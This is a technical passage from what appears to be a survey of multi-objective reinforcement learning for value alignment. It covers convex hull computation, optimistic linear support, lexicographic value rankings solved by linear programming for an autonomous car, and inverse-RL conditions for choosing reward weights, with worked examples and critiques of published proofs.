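Barrett and Narayanan tested the algorithm on a problem like those in strategy games. An agent starts from a home base on a grid, moves in four directions and collects two resources, which it can carry at the same time. It receives a reward of 1 for each resource it brings home. Each time it steps on one of two enemy squares, E1 and E2, it has a 10% chance of being attacked. If attacked, it receives a reward of −1, loses whatever it is carrying and returns home. Attacks and each of the two resources have separate rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9.

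With no negative weights, the algorithm found six optimal policies:

| Resources collected | Enemy squares crossed |
|---|---|
| Both | E1 and E2 |
| Both | E2 only |
| Resource 1 | E1, on the way out and back |
| Resource 1 | E1, once |
| Resource 1 | none |
| Resource 2 | none |

They also mapped the range of weights for which each policy is optimal. A designer who wants the agent to fetch resource 1 without meeting an enemy can pick any weights inside that policy's region. If she raises only the weight on attacks, the expected discounted number of attacks under the optimal policy either falls or stays the same.

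The table contains no policy that collects both resources and avoids both enemies, so no nonnegative values of the three weights make such a policy optimal. A designer who wants one can learn this from the hull instead of adjusting the weights indefinitely. She then knows that she has to change the rewards or accept another policy.

### The saving from a partial hull

A designer rarely needs the hull for all weights. In the worked example, the discarded vector (1, 0.5) is optimal for the weights (−1, −1.2). It scores −1.6, and the next-best vector scores −1.8. These weights would punish the agent for doing well on both objectives. Allowing only positive weights removes such vectors during every backup, so they don't generate further vectors in earlier states.

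Barrett and Narayanan estimate that each restriction on the sign of a weight halves the average work of computing a hull, so requiring all d weights to be positive reduces it by a factor of 2ᵈ, or 8 for three rewards. They also propose saving a short proof for each vector, such as a weight vector at which that vector is best. If all the proofs still hold in the next round, the algorithm can skip the full hull computation. This helps most near the end, when the vectors hardly change.

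Giving several rewards the same weight saves more computation. In the Public Civility Game, the weights have the form (1, w, w), so the designer can first add the two moral rewards together and compute a hull for two objectives instead of three. However, as described in the last section, she then cannot find separate, smaller weights for the norm and the praise.

### How large the hull can get

In the worst case, according to Barrett and Narayanan, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weights, so an MDP with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| policies on its hull.

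This can happen even with positive weights. Suppose an agent passes through n states in a row, and in the i-th state it can earn either 1 for the task or 1 for complying with the i-th norm. If the task's weight is 1, the agent should comply with a norm exactly when that norm's weight is above 1. The designer can set each weight independently, so each of the 2ⁿ policies is optimal for some weights. With 20 norms, the hull contains 1,048,576 policies.

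Now suppose all 20 norms share one reward and complying reduces the task reward by a different amount in each state. As the weight on the shared reward rises, the optimal action switches from pursuing the task to complying with the norm in one state after another. There are at most 20 switches, so the hull contains at most 21 of the agent's more than one million policies.

The hull is not always this small with two objectives, because actions usually also affect which states the agent reaches later. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) shows that if rewards are integers in a limited range, transitions are deterministic and episodes last at most d steps, there are at most (R × d + 1)^q different value vectors, where R is the size of the range and q the number of objectives. If any of these conditions fails, the number of Pareto-optimal vectors can grow exponentially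 with d. The hull may then also be large, although it does not contain all of these vectors.

Each backup takes longer as the sets grow. Shifting and scaling process each vector once, but adding two sets of n vectors in a straightforward way takes time proportional to at most n to the power 2⌊d/2⌋, where d is the number of objectives and the brackets mean rounding down. Barrett and Narayanan calculate the total running time by multiplying the time needed to solve the MDP for one reward by this factor. For sets of 10 vectors, the bound is 10,000 with four objectives and 1,000,000 with six. They note that much faster ways of adding sets exist for two and three objectives, and they expect the extra work to be tolerable for up to about five.

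Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) give a far lower factor, n log K, where n is the number of objectives and K is the number of policies on the hull. Formulas of this form are known for hulls in two or three dimensions, but there n is the number of points. For more than three objectives, the original bound is safer to use.

### Timings in WalkRoom

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the computation required in WalkRoom, a generator of artificial grid worlds. A WalkRoom grid has one dimension per objective, and each move along a dimension brings a penalty on its objective. The agent must reach one of several goals. The designer ranks the objectives, and the target policy reaches the goal that requires the least movement along the highest-ranked dimensions.

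The experiments covered 2 to 9 objectives and 2 to 9 cells per dimension, with ten runs for each of the 64 combinations, on a machine with 12 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. Half the combinations took at most 10 seconds, including all those with two or three objectives. Thirteen took more than 10 hours. The table shows the average times for 7 cells per dimension. The later steps are picking the target from the hull and solving the linear programme for the weights, which the next section explains. The times per state are calculated from the other columns.

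| Objectives | States | Hull (seconds) | Hull (milliseconds per state) | Later steps (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 48.8 | 2.9 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 696 | 5.9 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 823,543 | 17,272 | 21.0 | 0.013 |

Computing the hull takes almost all the time. With seven objectives it takes 4.8 hours, while the later steps take about a hundredth of a second. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that a designer who changes her ranking of the values can keep the hull and repeat only the later steps. The same is true if she chooses a different target on the hull.

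The total time rises almost 3,000-fold from four to seven objectives because both the number of states and the time per state grow. Each extra objective adds a dimension to the grid and multiplies the number of states by seven, which gives a factor of 343 over three steps. The time per state grows by a factor of about 8.7 overall, and the growth speeds up with each added objective, with factors of 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5.

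Larger hulls are probably the main reason for this acceleration, though the paper does not report their sizes. The vectors also get longer, the agent can move in more directions, and the paths to the goals may need more rounds of updates.

The distinction affects run-time estimates for other problems. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate 5 hours for Four-Room, a test environment with almost 700,000 states but only three objectives, because the seven-objective WalkRoom has more states. At the time per state measured with four objectives, Four-Room would take about half an hour. Neither figure is reliable for a different environment. For example, WalkRoom's description mentions no random moves, so its backups may never have to add sets, the operation that takes the most computation.

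### Querying one weight vector at a time

Optimistic linear support builds the hull one weight vector at a time. For each weight vector, it solves the resulting MDP with any single-reward method and records the value vector of the optimal policy. It then uses the results so far to choose the next weight vector.

In the worked example, solving for the first objective alone gives (2, 0), and solving for the second alone gives (0, 1.5). Their weighted values, 2 and 1.5w, are equal at w = 4/3. This is a corner weight, a point where the best policy found so far changes. Solving the MDP there gives a new vector, (1, 1), with a value of about 2.33 instead of 2. The new vector creates corners at w = 1 and w = 2. Solving at these two weights gives no higher values, so the hull is complete after solving the MDP five times.

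The method can consider only corner weights because the largest possible improvement over the policies found so far is always at one of them, according to a theorem by Roijers cited in *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When there are several corners, the method starts with the one where an optimistic upper bound allows the largest improvement. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses this procedure with a neural network as the solver.

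For two objectives and K vectors on the hull, the method solves the decision process up to 2K − 1 times, once to find each vector and once to check each corner between neighbours. The three policies of the Public Civility Game would take five solves. The method does not store the sets of vectors that convex hull value iteration keeps for every state and action, and a designer can use whatever solver already works for her environment. She can also stop early. If her target is (0, 1.5), only the corner at w = 2 matters, so she can skip the check at w = 1.

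Later versions reduce the work needed to find each solution. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) combines the method with successor features, which let an agent reuse what it has learned under earlier weights. On Deep Sea Treasure, a common test problem, it found a complete coverage set in 13 iterations. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) ranks the corners differently and proves that its method finishes after finitely many steps. In the worst case, it still has to test every corner, and problems with many objectives can have a very large number of corners.

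Painter and colleagues also save time by keeping sets of vectors, as convex hull value iteration does, but updating them only along simulated runs from the starting state. In their tests, this scaled better for a given computing budget. The result is approximate, so it may miss a rival policy and make the computed weight too small. With any of these methods, the designer can check for this error by solving the MDP once more at the proposed weights and comparing the optimal value with the target policy's.

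In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) search directly for a policy that meets hard requirements and balances the remaining objectives. Their program handled larger models and more objectives than two established tools, Storm and PRISM. The method suits a designer who can state what she wants as requirements but has not yet chosen a target policy.

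### Moving between neighbouring policies

The three optimal policies in the worked example change in one state at a time, in t at w = 1 and in s at w = 2. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that in discounted MDPs, neighbouring deterministic policies on the Pareto front also differ in only one state, except in a vanishingly small share of cases. Their front includes randomised policies, so its corners are the policies on the hull for positive weights.

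The algorithm solves the MDP once, at arbitrary positive weights, to find a first policy. It then evaluates all policies that differ from this one in a single state, discards any that another policy beats on every objective, and computes which of the remaining policies are neighbours of the first on the Pareto front. It repeats these steps for every new neighbour. With S states and A actions, each policy has S(A − 1) one-state variants, so an MDP with 20 states and four actions requires at most 60 evaluations per policy.

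Evaluating a given policy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one, which optimistic linear support has to do at every step. In tests with four objectives, Li and colleagues found that the running time of optimistic linear support grew much faster than that of their method. But the test MDPs had only five or eight states, so the comparison does not show how either method would perform with hundreds of thousands of states. The number of policies on the front still determines how many rounds their method needs.

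The proof assumes that the agent has a positive probability of starting in each state. The exceptions have probability zero if rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, but they may be more common in practice because designers tend to choose round numbers such as −1 and 10, which make exact ties more likely.

Two newer papers extend the theory. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) develops the set-valued form of the backup for randomised policies, since deterministic ones alone may not produce the whole front. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the one-state rule for agents judged by average cost per step instead of a discounted sum. They assume that under every policy the agent eventually stays within a single group of states and keeps revisiting them all. They also prove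 that each deterministic policy at a corner of the front is optimal for some strictly positive weights. For a sensor that decides when to transmit, they obtain the exact front without solving any MDP.

The most useful result for a designer who already has a target policy comes from Li and colleagues. They show that the policies that differ from the target in only one state determine all the faces of the front that meet at the target, and these faces mark the limits of the weights that make it optimal. In the MDP with 20 states and four actions, the designer would have to compare the target with 60 policies instead of over a trillion, without computing the rest of the hull. A later section covers this approach.

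## Ranked values and linear programming in an autonomous car

The Public Civility Game has one moral value, civility, but an autonomous car has to serve several: avoiding pedestrians, sparing its passengers bumpy ground, and reaching its destination. For such cases, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) have the designer rank the values. They take the best policy under that ranking as the target and use a linear programme to find weights that make it optimal.

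They call the ranked list a value system. Each value has one reward function, which is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for the rest. The agent's own task also counts as a value, which they call achievement, after an entry in a well-known list of ten basic human values. They do not allow achievement to rank first, on the principle that the end doesn't justify the means.

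The formal rule is weaker than the principle because it requires only that some value rank above achievement. A designer may therefore put comfort first, achievement second and safety last. The car would then avoid bumps wherever it could but run over pedestrians whenever that saved time. The ranking also cannot represent values of equal importance. The paper notes that bioethicists regard autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice as equal in principle, although ranking them for a particular application is common.

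A ranking, however, removes the need to assume that a single policy maximizes both moral rewards, which the designer had to check in the Public Civility Game. Under a ranking, a finite MDP always has a best policy, because the higher-ranked value takes priority in every conflict. For example, if an agent can earn praise only by breaking a norm, a designer who ranks the norm above praise can target a policy that follows the norm.

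### From a ranking to weights

The method depends on a theorem that, in a finite MDP, every lexicographic order of the objectives has some positive weights that make the lexicographically best policies the only optimal ones. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove it by induction on the number of objectives, starting with two.

With two objectives, the designer sets the weight on the lower-ranked one to 1 and the weight on the higher-ranked one above the largest threshold ratio, as in the garden example. Any policy that does worse than the target policy on the higher-ranked objective then has a lower weighted total. A policy that ties with the target on that objective does no better on the lower-ranked one, so its total is no higher.

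With three objectives, she first finds weights for the two lower-ranked ones and uses them to merge their rewards into one. That leaves two objectives, the merged one and the highest, so she uses the two-objective argument to find the last weight. She can add more objectives above these in the same way, one at a time.

The published proof has a gap at the merging step. It uses weights that work for the lower objectives when all policies are allowed. But the highest objective may exclude the policy that is best under those weights, and the same weights may rank the remaining policies wrongly.

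Suppose three actions have the reward vectors (0, 10, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (5, 0, 1), and the designer ranks the third objective highest, then the second, then the first. Her target is the second action, which ties with the third action on the third objective and beats it on the second. Without the third objective, the first action would be best, and weights of 1 and 0.6 on the first two objectives make it optimal, with a score of 6 against 0.6 for the second action and 5 for the third. Under these weights, the third action beats the target by 4.4, and no weight on the third objective can change that because both actions earn 1 there.

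The designer can close the gap by first solving the MDP for the highest objective and deleting every action that is not optimal for it. The remaining actions form a smaller finite MDP in which all policies tie on that objective, and she then looks for weights on the lower objectives. In the example, only the second and third actions remain, and the second scores higher when the middle weight is above 5. For the second action to score higher than the first as well, the top weight must be more than nine times the middle one. The weights (1, 6, 55) meet both conditions, giving the second action a score of 61 and the other two 60 each. The theorem therefore holds, but its proof needs this extra step.

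Every lexicographically best policy therefore lies on the convex hull, so a designer who ranks her objectives never chooses a target like the garden's corner route, which no weight makes optimal. But not every policy on the hull is lexicographically best. The edge route is on the hull, but ranking the norm first selects the detour, and ranking the task first selects the route across the beds.

Sherali and Soyster proved the corresponding result for linear programmes in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), where "preemptive" means ranked and "nonpreemptive" means weighted. Solving a linear programme means finding the best point in a region with flat sides. If the region is bounded, at least one best point is a corner. There are finitely many corners, so a large enough weight on the higher-ranked objective gives every corner that falls short on that objective a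 lower weighted total than the corners that do best on it, as with policies.

The result for MDPs can be seen as a special case. The unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. These numbers satisfy a set of linear equations, each objective is a weighted sum of the numbers, and the corners of the feasible region correspond to deterministic policies.

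The result can fail when the sides are curved. For example, on a disc of radius 1 around the origin, a designer who ranks height first and distance to the right second wants the topmost point, (0, 1). But if she gives distance weight 1 and height weight w, the best point lies to the right of the top however large w is, because a small step to the right from the top reduces height very little.

Finding the weights is a separate problem, which *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) addressed for ranked programmes in general. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev (2018) point out in *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* that the search can take a long time. Their own approach uses an infinitely large number, the grossone, to express that one objective is incomparably more important than another.

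Another traditional approach solves a series of programmes, one for each objective in order of rank, and needs no weights. This would be enough for a designer who only wanted a plan for the car, but training a standard reinforcement learning agent requires finite weights because the agent learns from a single, finite reward.

### The linear programme

The algorithm first computes the partial convex hull for positive weights, which takes almost all the computing time. It then sorts the policies on the hull by the designer's ranking, and the first one is the target. Write V\* for the target's value vector, V for a rival's and w for the weight vector. The last step is to solve this problem:

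minimise w · V\*

subject to w · V\* ≥ w · V + ε for every rival on the partial hull,

wᵢ > 0 for every objective i,

w = 1 for the task.

The value vectors are known from the hull, so only the weights are unknown. The weights are multiplied only by constants, so the problem is linear. With n objectives there are n − 1 weights to find, because the task's weight is fixed. Each rival adds one inequality, or one per starting state if the agent can start in several states. In that case, the designer minimises the target's weighted value averaged over the starting states according to their probabilities.

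The margin ε has to be small enough for a solution to exist. Suppose one value ranks below the task, and another policy scores higher than the target policy on that value, ties with it on every higher-ranked value, and scores 0.05 lower on the task. With the task's weight at 1, the target policy can lead the other by at most 0.05, so the linear programme has no solution if the margin is set to 0.1.

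Before using a solver, the designer also has to replace the condition that weights be positive with a lower bound such as 0.01. Otherwise, if the best choice is to make a weight as small as possible, the problem has no optimal solution, because there is no smallest positive number.

### Four actions and three sets of weights

The one-state example from the first section shows how much the weights can vary. The designer ranks objective 3 highest, then objective 1, then objective 2. The table lists the four actions in the order of her ranking, with their weighted sums under the two weight vectors that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues offer and a third, smaller one.

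| Action | Rewards | Weights (10, 1, 100) | Weights (3, 1, 4) | Weights (1, 1, 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (target) | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 8.84 |
| Second | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 0.84 |
| Fourth | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 8.46 |
| First | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8.77 |

Both of the paper's weight vectors reproduce the whole ranking from top to bottom. The embedding problem doesn't require this. An agent that takes the best action never has to choose among the others, so only the comparisons with the target matter. With a weight of 1 on the first two objectives and w on the third, the conditions are:

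- The target beats the first action when 7 + 8w > 9 − w, so w > 2/9.
- The target beats the fourth action when 7 + 8w > 8 + 2w, so w > 1/6.
- The target beats the second action when 7 + 8w > −1 + 8w, which always holds.

A weight of 0.23 is therefore enough, since 2/9 is about 0.222. At that weight, the losing actions rank in the reverse of the designer's order. To keep her order, the second action would also have to score higher than the fourth, which requires −1 + 8w > 8 + 2w, or w > 1.5. That weight would be almost seven times as large and would not change what the agent does.

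The linear programme allows even smaller weights. Suppose the second objective is the task, with its weight fixed at 1. With a lower bound of 0.01 on the other weights and a margin of 0.01, the solution is about (0.01, 1, 0.113). The target policy then has a value of 3.95, compared with 3.94 for the best alternative.

A tiny change in the rewards can change the target policy and make it require a very large weight. Suppose a rounding error turned the second action's reward of 8 on the third objective into 8.001. The two best actions would no longer tie, and the second action would become the target, although it earns 3 less than the third action on the first objective and 5 less on the second. With a weight of 1 on each of those two objectives, the third objective would need a weight above 8,000. Convex hull value iteration yields approximate values, so a designer should treat values that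 differ by no more than the possible error as tied before sorting the policies.

### The autonomous car

The car drives across a small grid towards its destination while two pedestrians walk around. In each step it can move 0, 1 or 2 cells up, left or right. The pedestrians always walk anticlockwise, choose at random between two crosswalks, and in one cell have a 50% chance of stopping for a step. The state contains the positions of the car and both pedestrians.

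The achievement reward is 14 when the car arrives and −1 at all other steps. Driving over a bumpy area gives a comfort reward of −10, and hitting a pedestrian gives a safety reward of −10. The designer ranks safety first, comfort second and achievement third.

The partial hull contains 14 policies. The target policy has the value vector (6, 0, 0) for achievement, comfort and safety, in that order, so it reaches the destination without hitting anybody or crossing a bump. The policy with the highest achievement value has (10, −20, −7.5). If rewards are not discounted, achievement values of 6 and 10 mean that the car arrives on the ninth and fifth steps, respectively, so avoiding people and bumps adds about four steps.

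With 14 policies and one starting state, the linear programme has 13 inequalities and two unknown weights. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report the solution (1, 0.75, 0.55). With these weights, the target policy scores 6 and the fastest policy scores 10 − 15 − 4.125 = −9.125. They then trained an agent on the scalarised reward with Q-learning, as in the Public Civility Game. Its rewards per episode settled at (6, 0, 0), the target's values, so these weights are large enough for a basic learner in this grid. They did not test whether smaller weights would also work.

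The paper is inconsistent about which of the last two numbers is the safety value. It defines the order as achievement, comfort, safety, but another sentence gives the fastest policy's safety value as −20 and its comfort value as −7.5. The defined order, which makes comfort −20 and safety −7.5, fits the environment better. Bumps don't move, so a car that ignores the pedestrians and always takes the same route crosses a whole number of bumps, and the penalty for two is exactly 20. Pedestrians move at random, so the average penalty for hitting them can be a fraction such as 7.5.

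### Why the weights are not priorities

On this reading, safety has a weight of 0.55 and comfort a weight of 0.75, although the designer ranks safety higher. The scalarised reward subtracts 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for crossing a bump. These weights do no harm in the original grid, because the car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps. But if roadworks left only two routes that took equally long, and the car had to cross a bump on one or hit a pedestrian on the other, an agent that optimises this reward would hit the pedestrian.

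The ranking describes which value the designer would protect in a conflict, but the weight a value needs depends on how much competing policies gain on the task by violating it and how often they violate it. A shortcut that saves one step and has a 20% probability of hitting a pedestrian has an expected safety penalty of 2, so the weight must exceed 0.5 to rule it out. If the collision probability is 1%, the expected penalty is 0.1 and the weight must exceed 10.

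The published weight of 0.55 is enough, so the original grid cannot contain the second kind of shortcut. If a new crossing saved the car one step, with no bumps but a 10% risk of a collision, the shortcut would score 7 − 0.55 = 6.45. The target scores only 6, so the car would take the shortcut.

Changing the ranking shows more directly that the weights do not encode it. Suppose the designer puts comfort above safety and leaves achievement last. The target is still (6, 0, 0), because this policy has the best possible value on both comfort and safety. The rivals are also the same, so the linear programme does not change. The ranking affects the programme only through the choice of target, which is the same for both rankings.

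The designer can add her priorities to the programme as further inequalities. She might require the safety weight to be at least twice the comfort weight, which keeps the programme linear. In the car's environment, such a requirement never makes the problem unsolvable. No policy has a safety value above 0, so raising the safety weight cannot reduce the target policy's advantage over any other policy. The weights (1, 0.75, 1.5) make the same policy optimal, and at the roadworks the car would cross the bump. These weights still don't rank safety strictly above comfort, since the car would hit a pedestrian to avoid three bumps, taking a penalty of 15 instead of 22.5.

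The designer may not want a strict ranking either. Suppose every route to the destination carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a collision. Driving would then have a safety value of −0.01 and staying parked a value of 0, so ranking safety first would make staying parked the target policy. If driving is worth 20 more than parking on the task, the safety weight would have to exceed 2,000 to make parking optimal. Many designers would presumably accept a small enough risk. They can use a weight to set how much risk to accept for a given time saving, but a ranking that puts safety first doesn't allow this tradeoff because it treats any risk as too high.

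Rankings also produce only a few of the policies that weights can. Three values can be ranked in six ways, and the rule that achievement must not come first leaves four. Two of these four lead to the target (6, 0, 0), so at most three of the car's 14 hull policies are best under a permitted ranking. The linear programme can find weights for any of the 14 if the margin is small enough. A designer who prefers a compromise, such as a faster ride with an occasional bump, can skip the sorting step and enter that policy as the target.

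### What the programme minimises

The programme minimises the target's weighted value, but in the car's case that value is 6 for any weights on comfort and safety, as noted in the first section. Every weight vector that satisfies the inequalities is therefore an equally good solution, and which one the designer gets depends on how her solver searches. Since comfort and safety values are never positive, multiplying both weights by 10 or by 1,000 keeps all the inequalities true, so (1, 750, 550) is as correct a solution as (1, 0.75, 0.55).

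The published weights may still be close to the smallest, but the programme does not guarantee it. If the fastest policy were the only rival policy, a comfort weight just above 0.2 and a tiny safety weight would be enough. Weights near 0.75 and 0.55 are necessary only if some of the other 12 rivals are much harder to beat.

The later journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), considers several rankings for the car. According to its abstract, the ethical behaviour differs with the order of the values. The abstract again describes the method as a combination of multi-objective reinforcement learning and linear programming, without specifying what the programme minimises. In the 2023 environment, swapping safety and comfort cannot change the target, so only a ranking with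 achievement in the middle could lead to different behaviour.

With such a ranking, the 2023 objective can select the largest weight instead of the smallest. Suppose the designer ranks safety first, achievement second and comfort third, and crossing one bump saves the car two steps. The target policy now has value (8, −10, 0), and a rival, the careful policy, has value (6, 0, 0). With a margin of 0.1, the comfort weight w must satisfy 8 − 10w ≥ 6.1, so w is at most 0.19. The target's weighted value is 7.9 when w is 0.01 and 6.1 when w is 0.19.

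Minimising that value therefore gives a weight of 0.19, the largest this inequality permits, and reduces the target's lead to the minimum margin. Minimising the sum of the weights, as the designer does in the Travelling Merchant environment discussed below, would instead give the lower bound of 0.01 if no other rival required a larger weight, and the target would lead by 1.9.

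## Finding weights for a known policy without the convex hull

The linear programme for the autonomous car compares the target policy with every other policy on the partial convex hull, and computing the hull takes almost all of the time. A designer who already knows her target policy can skip computing the hull. The target is optimal when the weights satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each action that the target does not take in each state. She can write down these inequalities without finding any other policy.

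### The condition from inverse reinforcement learning

The inequalities come from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Let π be the policy, and let R list the reward of every state. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

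(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π is the transition matrix when the agent follows π, P_a is the transition matrix when it takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix.

The formula is easier to read from right to left. A state's value under π is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) derives step by step. Multiplying V by P_π or P_a gives the expected value of the next state after π's own action or after a. The condition therefore compares action values, which is how *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains it. It requires that the agent cannot gain in any state by taking another action once and then returning to π.

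Checking single departures from π is enough, even though a rival policy can depart many times. Suppose no single departure increases the agent's expected discounted reward. An agent that departs twice gains nothing from the second departure, so it would do at least as well by following π after the first. That leaves a single departure, which also gains nothing. The same argument covers any finite number of departures. Infinitely many don't help either, because discounting makes the effect of the distant ones negligible.

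### From rewards to weights

Ng and Russell solve for a whole reward function, with a separate number for every state. The designer has far fewer unknowns, because she already has the reward functions and only needs their weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) similarly restricted the problem by assuming that an expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features.

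Write V\*(s) for the target's value vector from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the value vector of taking action a once in s and following the target afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V\*(s′)]

The target is optimal in every state if and only if

w · V\*(s) ≥ w · Q\*(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

The designer finds V\* by evaluating the target once for each objective, and Q\* follows by simple arithmetic. Only w is then unknown.

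In the two-step MDP from the section on convex hull value iteration, the target policy has value (0, 1.5). It takes b in s and the action with reward (0, 2) in t. The choice in t again requires w ≥ 1. In s, taking a once and then following the target is worth (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 1), so the choice of b requires 1.5w ≥ 1 + w, or w ≥ 2. This is the same threshold the hull gave, but the designer doesn't have to compute the other policies' value vectors.

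A policy gives one inequality for each pair of a state and an alternative action, so the earlier MDP with 20 states and four actions has 20 × 3 = 60. The hull can contain far more policies than that. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes*, call listing all Pareto-optimal deterministic policies onerous, but consider an exhaustive search possible for problems of moderate size.

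Li and colleagues also make 60 comparisons, but they compare the target with policies that always take a different action in one state. The two tests give the same result because a policy that always takes a in s gains or loses the same amount at each visit to s. Its total advantage is the advantage of a single departure multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits, which is positive if the agent ever reaches s. The designer can therefore test the single departures without evaluating 60 more policies.

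Many of the inequalities are redundant. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the example of a grid of white and shaded cells, with one weight for each colour and γ = 0.9. From one state, the policy goes through five white cells to avoid a shortcut through a white, a shaded and a white cell. This gives w₁ ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ = 2.539w₀, where w₀ is the weight for white cells and w₁ the weight for shaded ones. The only other inequality needed is w₀ ≤ 0.

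Suppose every cell gives a reward of −1 for the task, and a shaded cell also gives a reward of −1 for a norm. If the task's weight is 1, the norm's weight must be at least 1.539 for the desired policy to be optimal.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the inequalities to describe all the weights that make a policy optimal. The designer can find the smallest of these weights by fixing the task's weight at 1, adding a margin and minimising the sum of the weights. These steps keep the problem linear, so the method needs only a short derivation from the standard optimality condition.

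Inverse reinforcement learning needs a different objective because the scale of its reward isn't fixed. Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that maximises the gap between the best action and the next best, summed over states. A designer with a fixed task reward doesn't have the zero-reward problem.

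### Computing a ranked target

If the designer has a ranking of objectives instead of a policy, she first has to find the target. She can do this by applying the deletion step from the last section to one objective after another:

1. Solve the MDP for the highest-ranked objective alone.
2. In each state, keep the actions that tie for the best value on that objective and delete the rest.
3. Solve the smaller MDP for the next objective, delete again, and continue down the ranking.

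Every policy that uses only the surviving actions is lexicographically best from every state. In the two-step MDP, suppose the second objective ranks first. In t, the choice (0, 2) survives. In s, action b survives because it is worth 1.5 on that objective and a is worth only 1. Each state has only one action left, so the first objective isn't needed to break ties.

### Where the margin applies

The margin ε should apply only to the deleted actions. If two actions remain in the same state, both give the agent the same value vector, so they have equal weighted values under every weight vector. Requiring one to exceed the other by ε would mean 0 ≥ ε, and the linear programme would have no solution.

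If every deleted action has a weighted value at least ε below the best in its state, the remaining actions alone have the highest weighted value in each state. Li and colleagues show that an optimal policy, randomised or not, uses only such actions, so every optimal policy is a target policy. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that, for a single policy, strict inequalities hold if and only if that policy is the unique optimum. In the two-step MDP, a margin of ε = 0.1 raises the smallest weight w from 2 to 2.2, because 1.5w must be at least 1 + w + 0.1.

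This margin is the target policy's lead over a rival, measured in the state where the rival departs from it. Measured from the start, the lead can be much smaller if the agent reaches that state late or rarely. In the Public Civility Game with w = 0.71, the Ethical policy leads the Regimented one by 0.1 measured from the fifth step, but by only 0.024 measured from the first. A designer who wants a certain lead from the start has to require a larger margin in the later states.

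For some target policies, no weights give a positive margin. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes three cases for unrestricted rewards: no nonzero reward makes the policy optimal, some nonzero reward makes it optimal but only tied with other policies, or some reward makes it strictly optimal. The same cases arise with weights. In the garden, the detour can be strictly optimal and the corner route can never be optimal. A route with the value vector (6, −1) would lie halfway between the edge route and the detour, so it could tie with them at w = 2 but never beat both.

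To find out which case applies, the designer can treat ε as a variable, put an upper limit on the weights and maximise ε. A positive maximum means the target can be strictly optimal, zero means it can only tie, and a negative maximum means no weights within the limit make it optimal in every state.

### Requiring optimality only from the start

An agent that always starts in the same place may never enter some states, and the designer may not care what it would do there. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a condition that tests a policy only from its starting distribution. Their unknowns are the reward and a number v(s) for each state. With the reward restricted to a weighted sum and a single starting state s₀, the condition becomes

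v(s) ≥ w · r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state s and every action a,

v(s₀) ≤ w · V\*(s₀).

The first line keeps v(s) at or above the highest weighted value that any policy can reach from s. The second requires the target policy's weighted value from the start state s₀ to be at least v(s₀), so no policy can do better than the target from s₀. No term multiplies a weight by a state value, so the problem is still linear. With 20 states and four actions, it has 81 inequalities, and 20 more unknowns than the version for all states.

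A small example shows the difference. In the starting state, the target policy takes an action worth (0, 2) and the episode ends. The alternative action earns (1, 0) and leads to a state u, where the agent chooses between (3, 0) and (0, 1). The target policy never reaches u, but it would choose (0, 1) there. The discount factor is 0.5.

The target is optimal in every state only if w ≥ 3, because of the choice in u. If it only has to be optimal from the start, w ≥ 1.25 is enough, because 2w must be at least 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Deleting the inequality for u from the first version would give too low a bound. The remaining inequality, 2w ≥ 1 + 0.5w, or w ≥ 2/3, assumes that an agent arriving in u would choose (0, 1). At w = 0.7, the agent would choose (3, 0) instead, so the alternative would be worth 2.5 and the target only 1.4.

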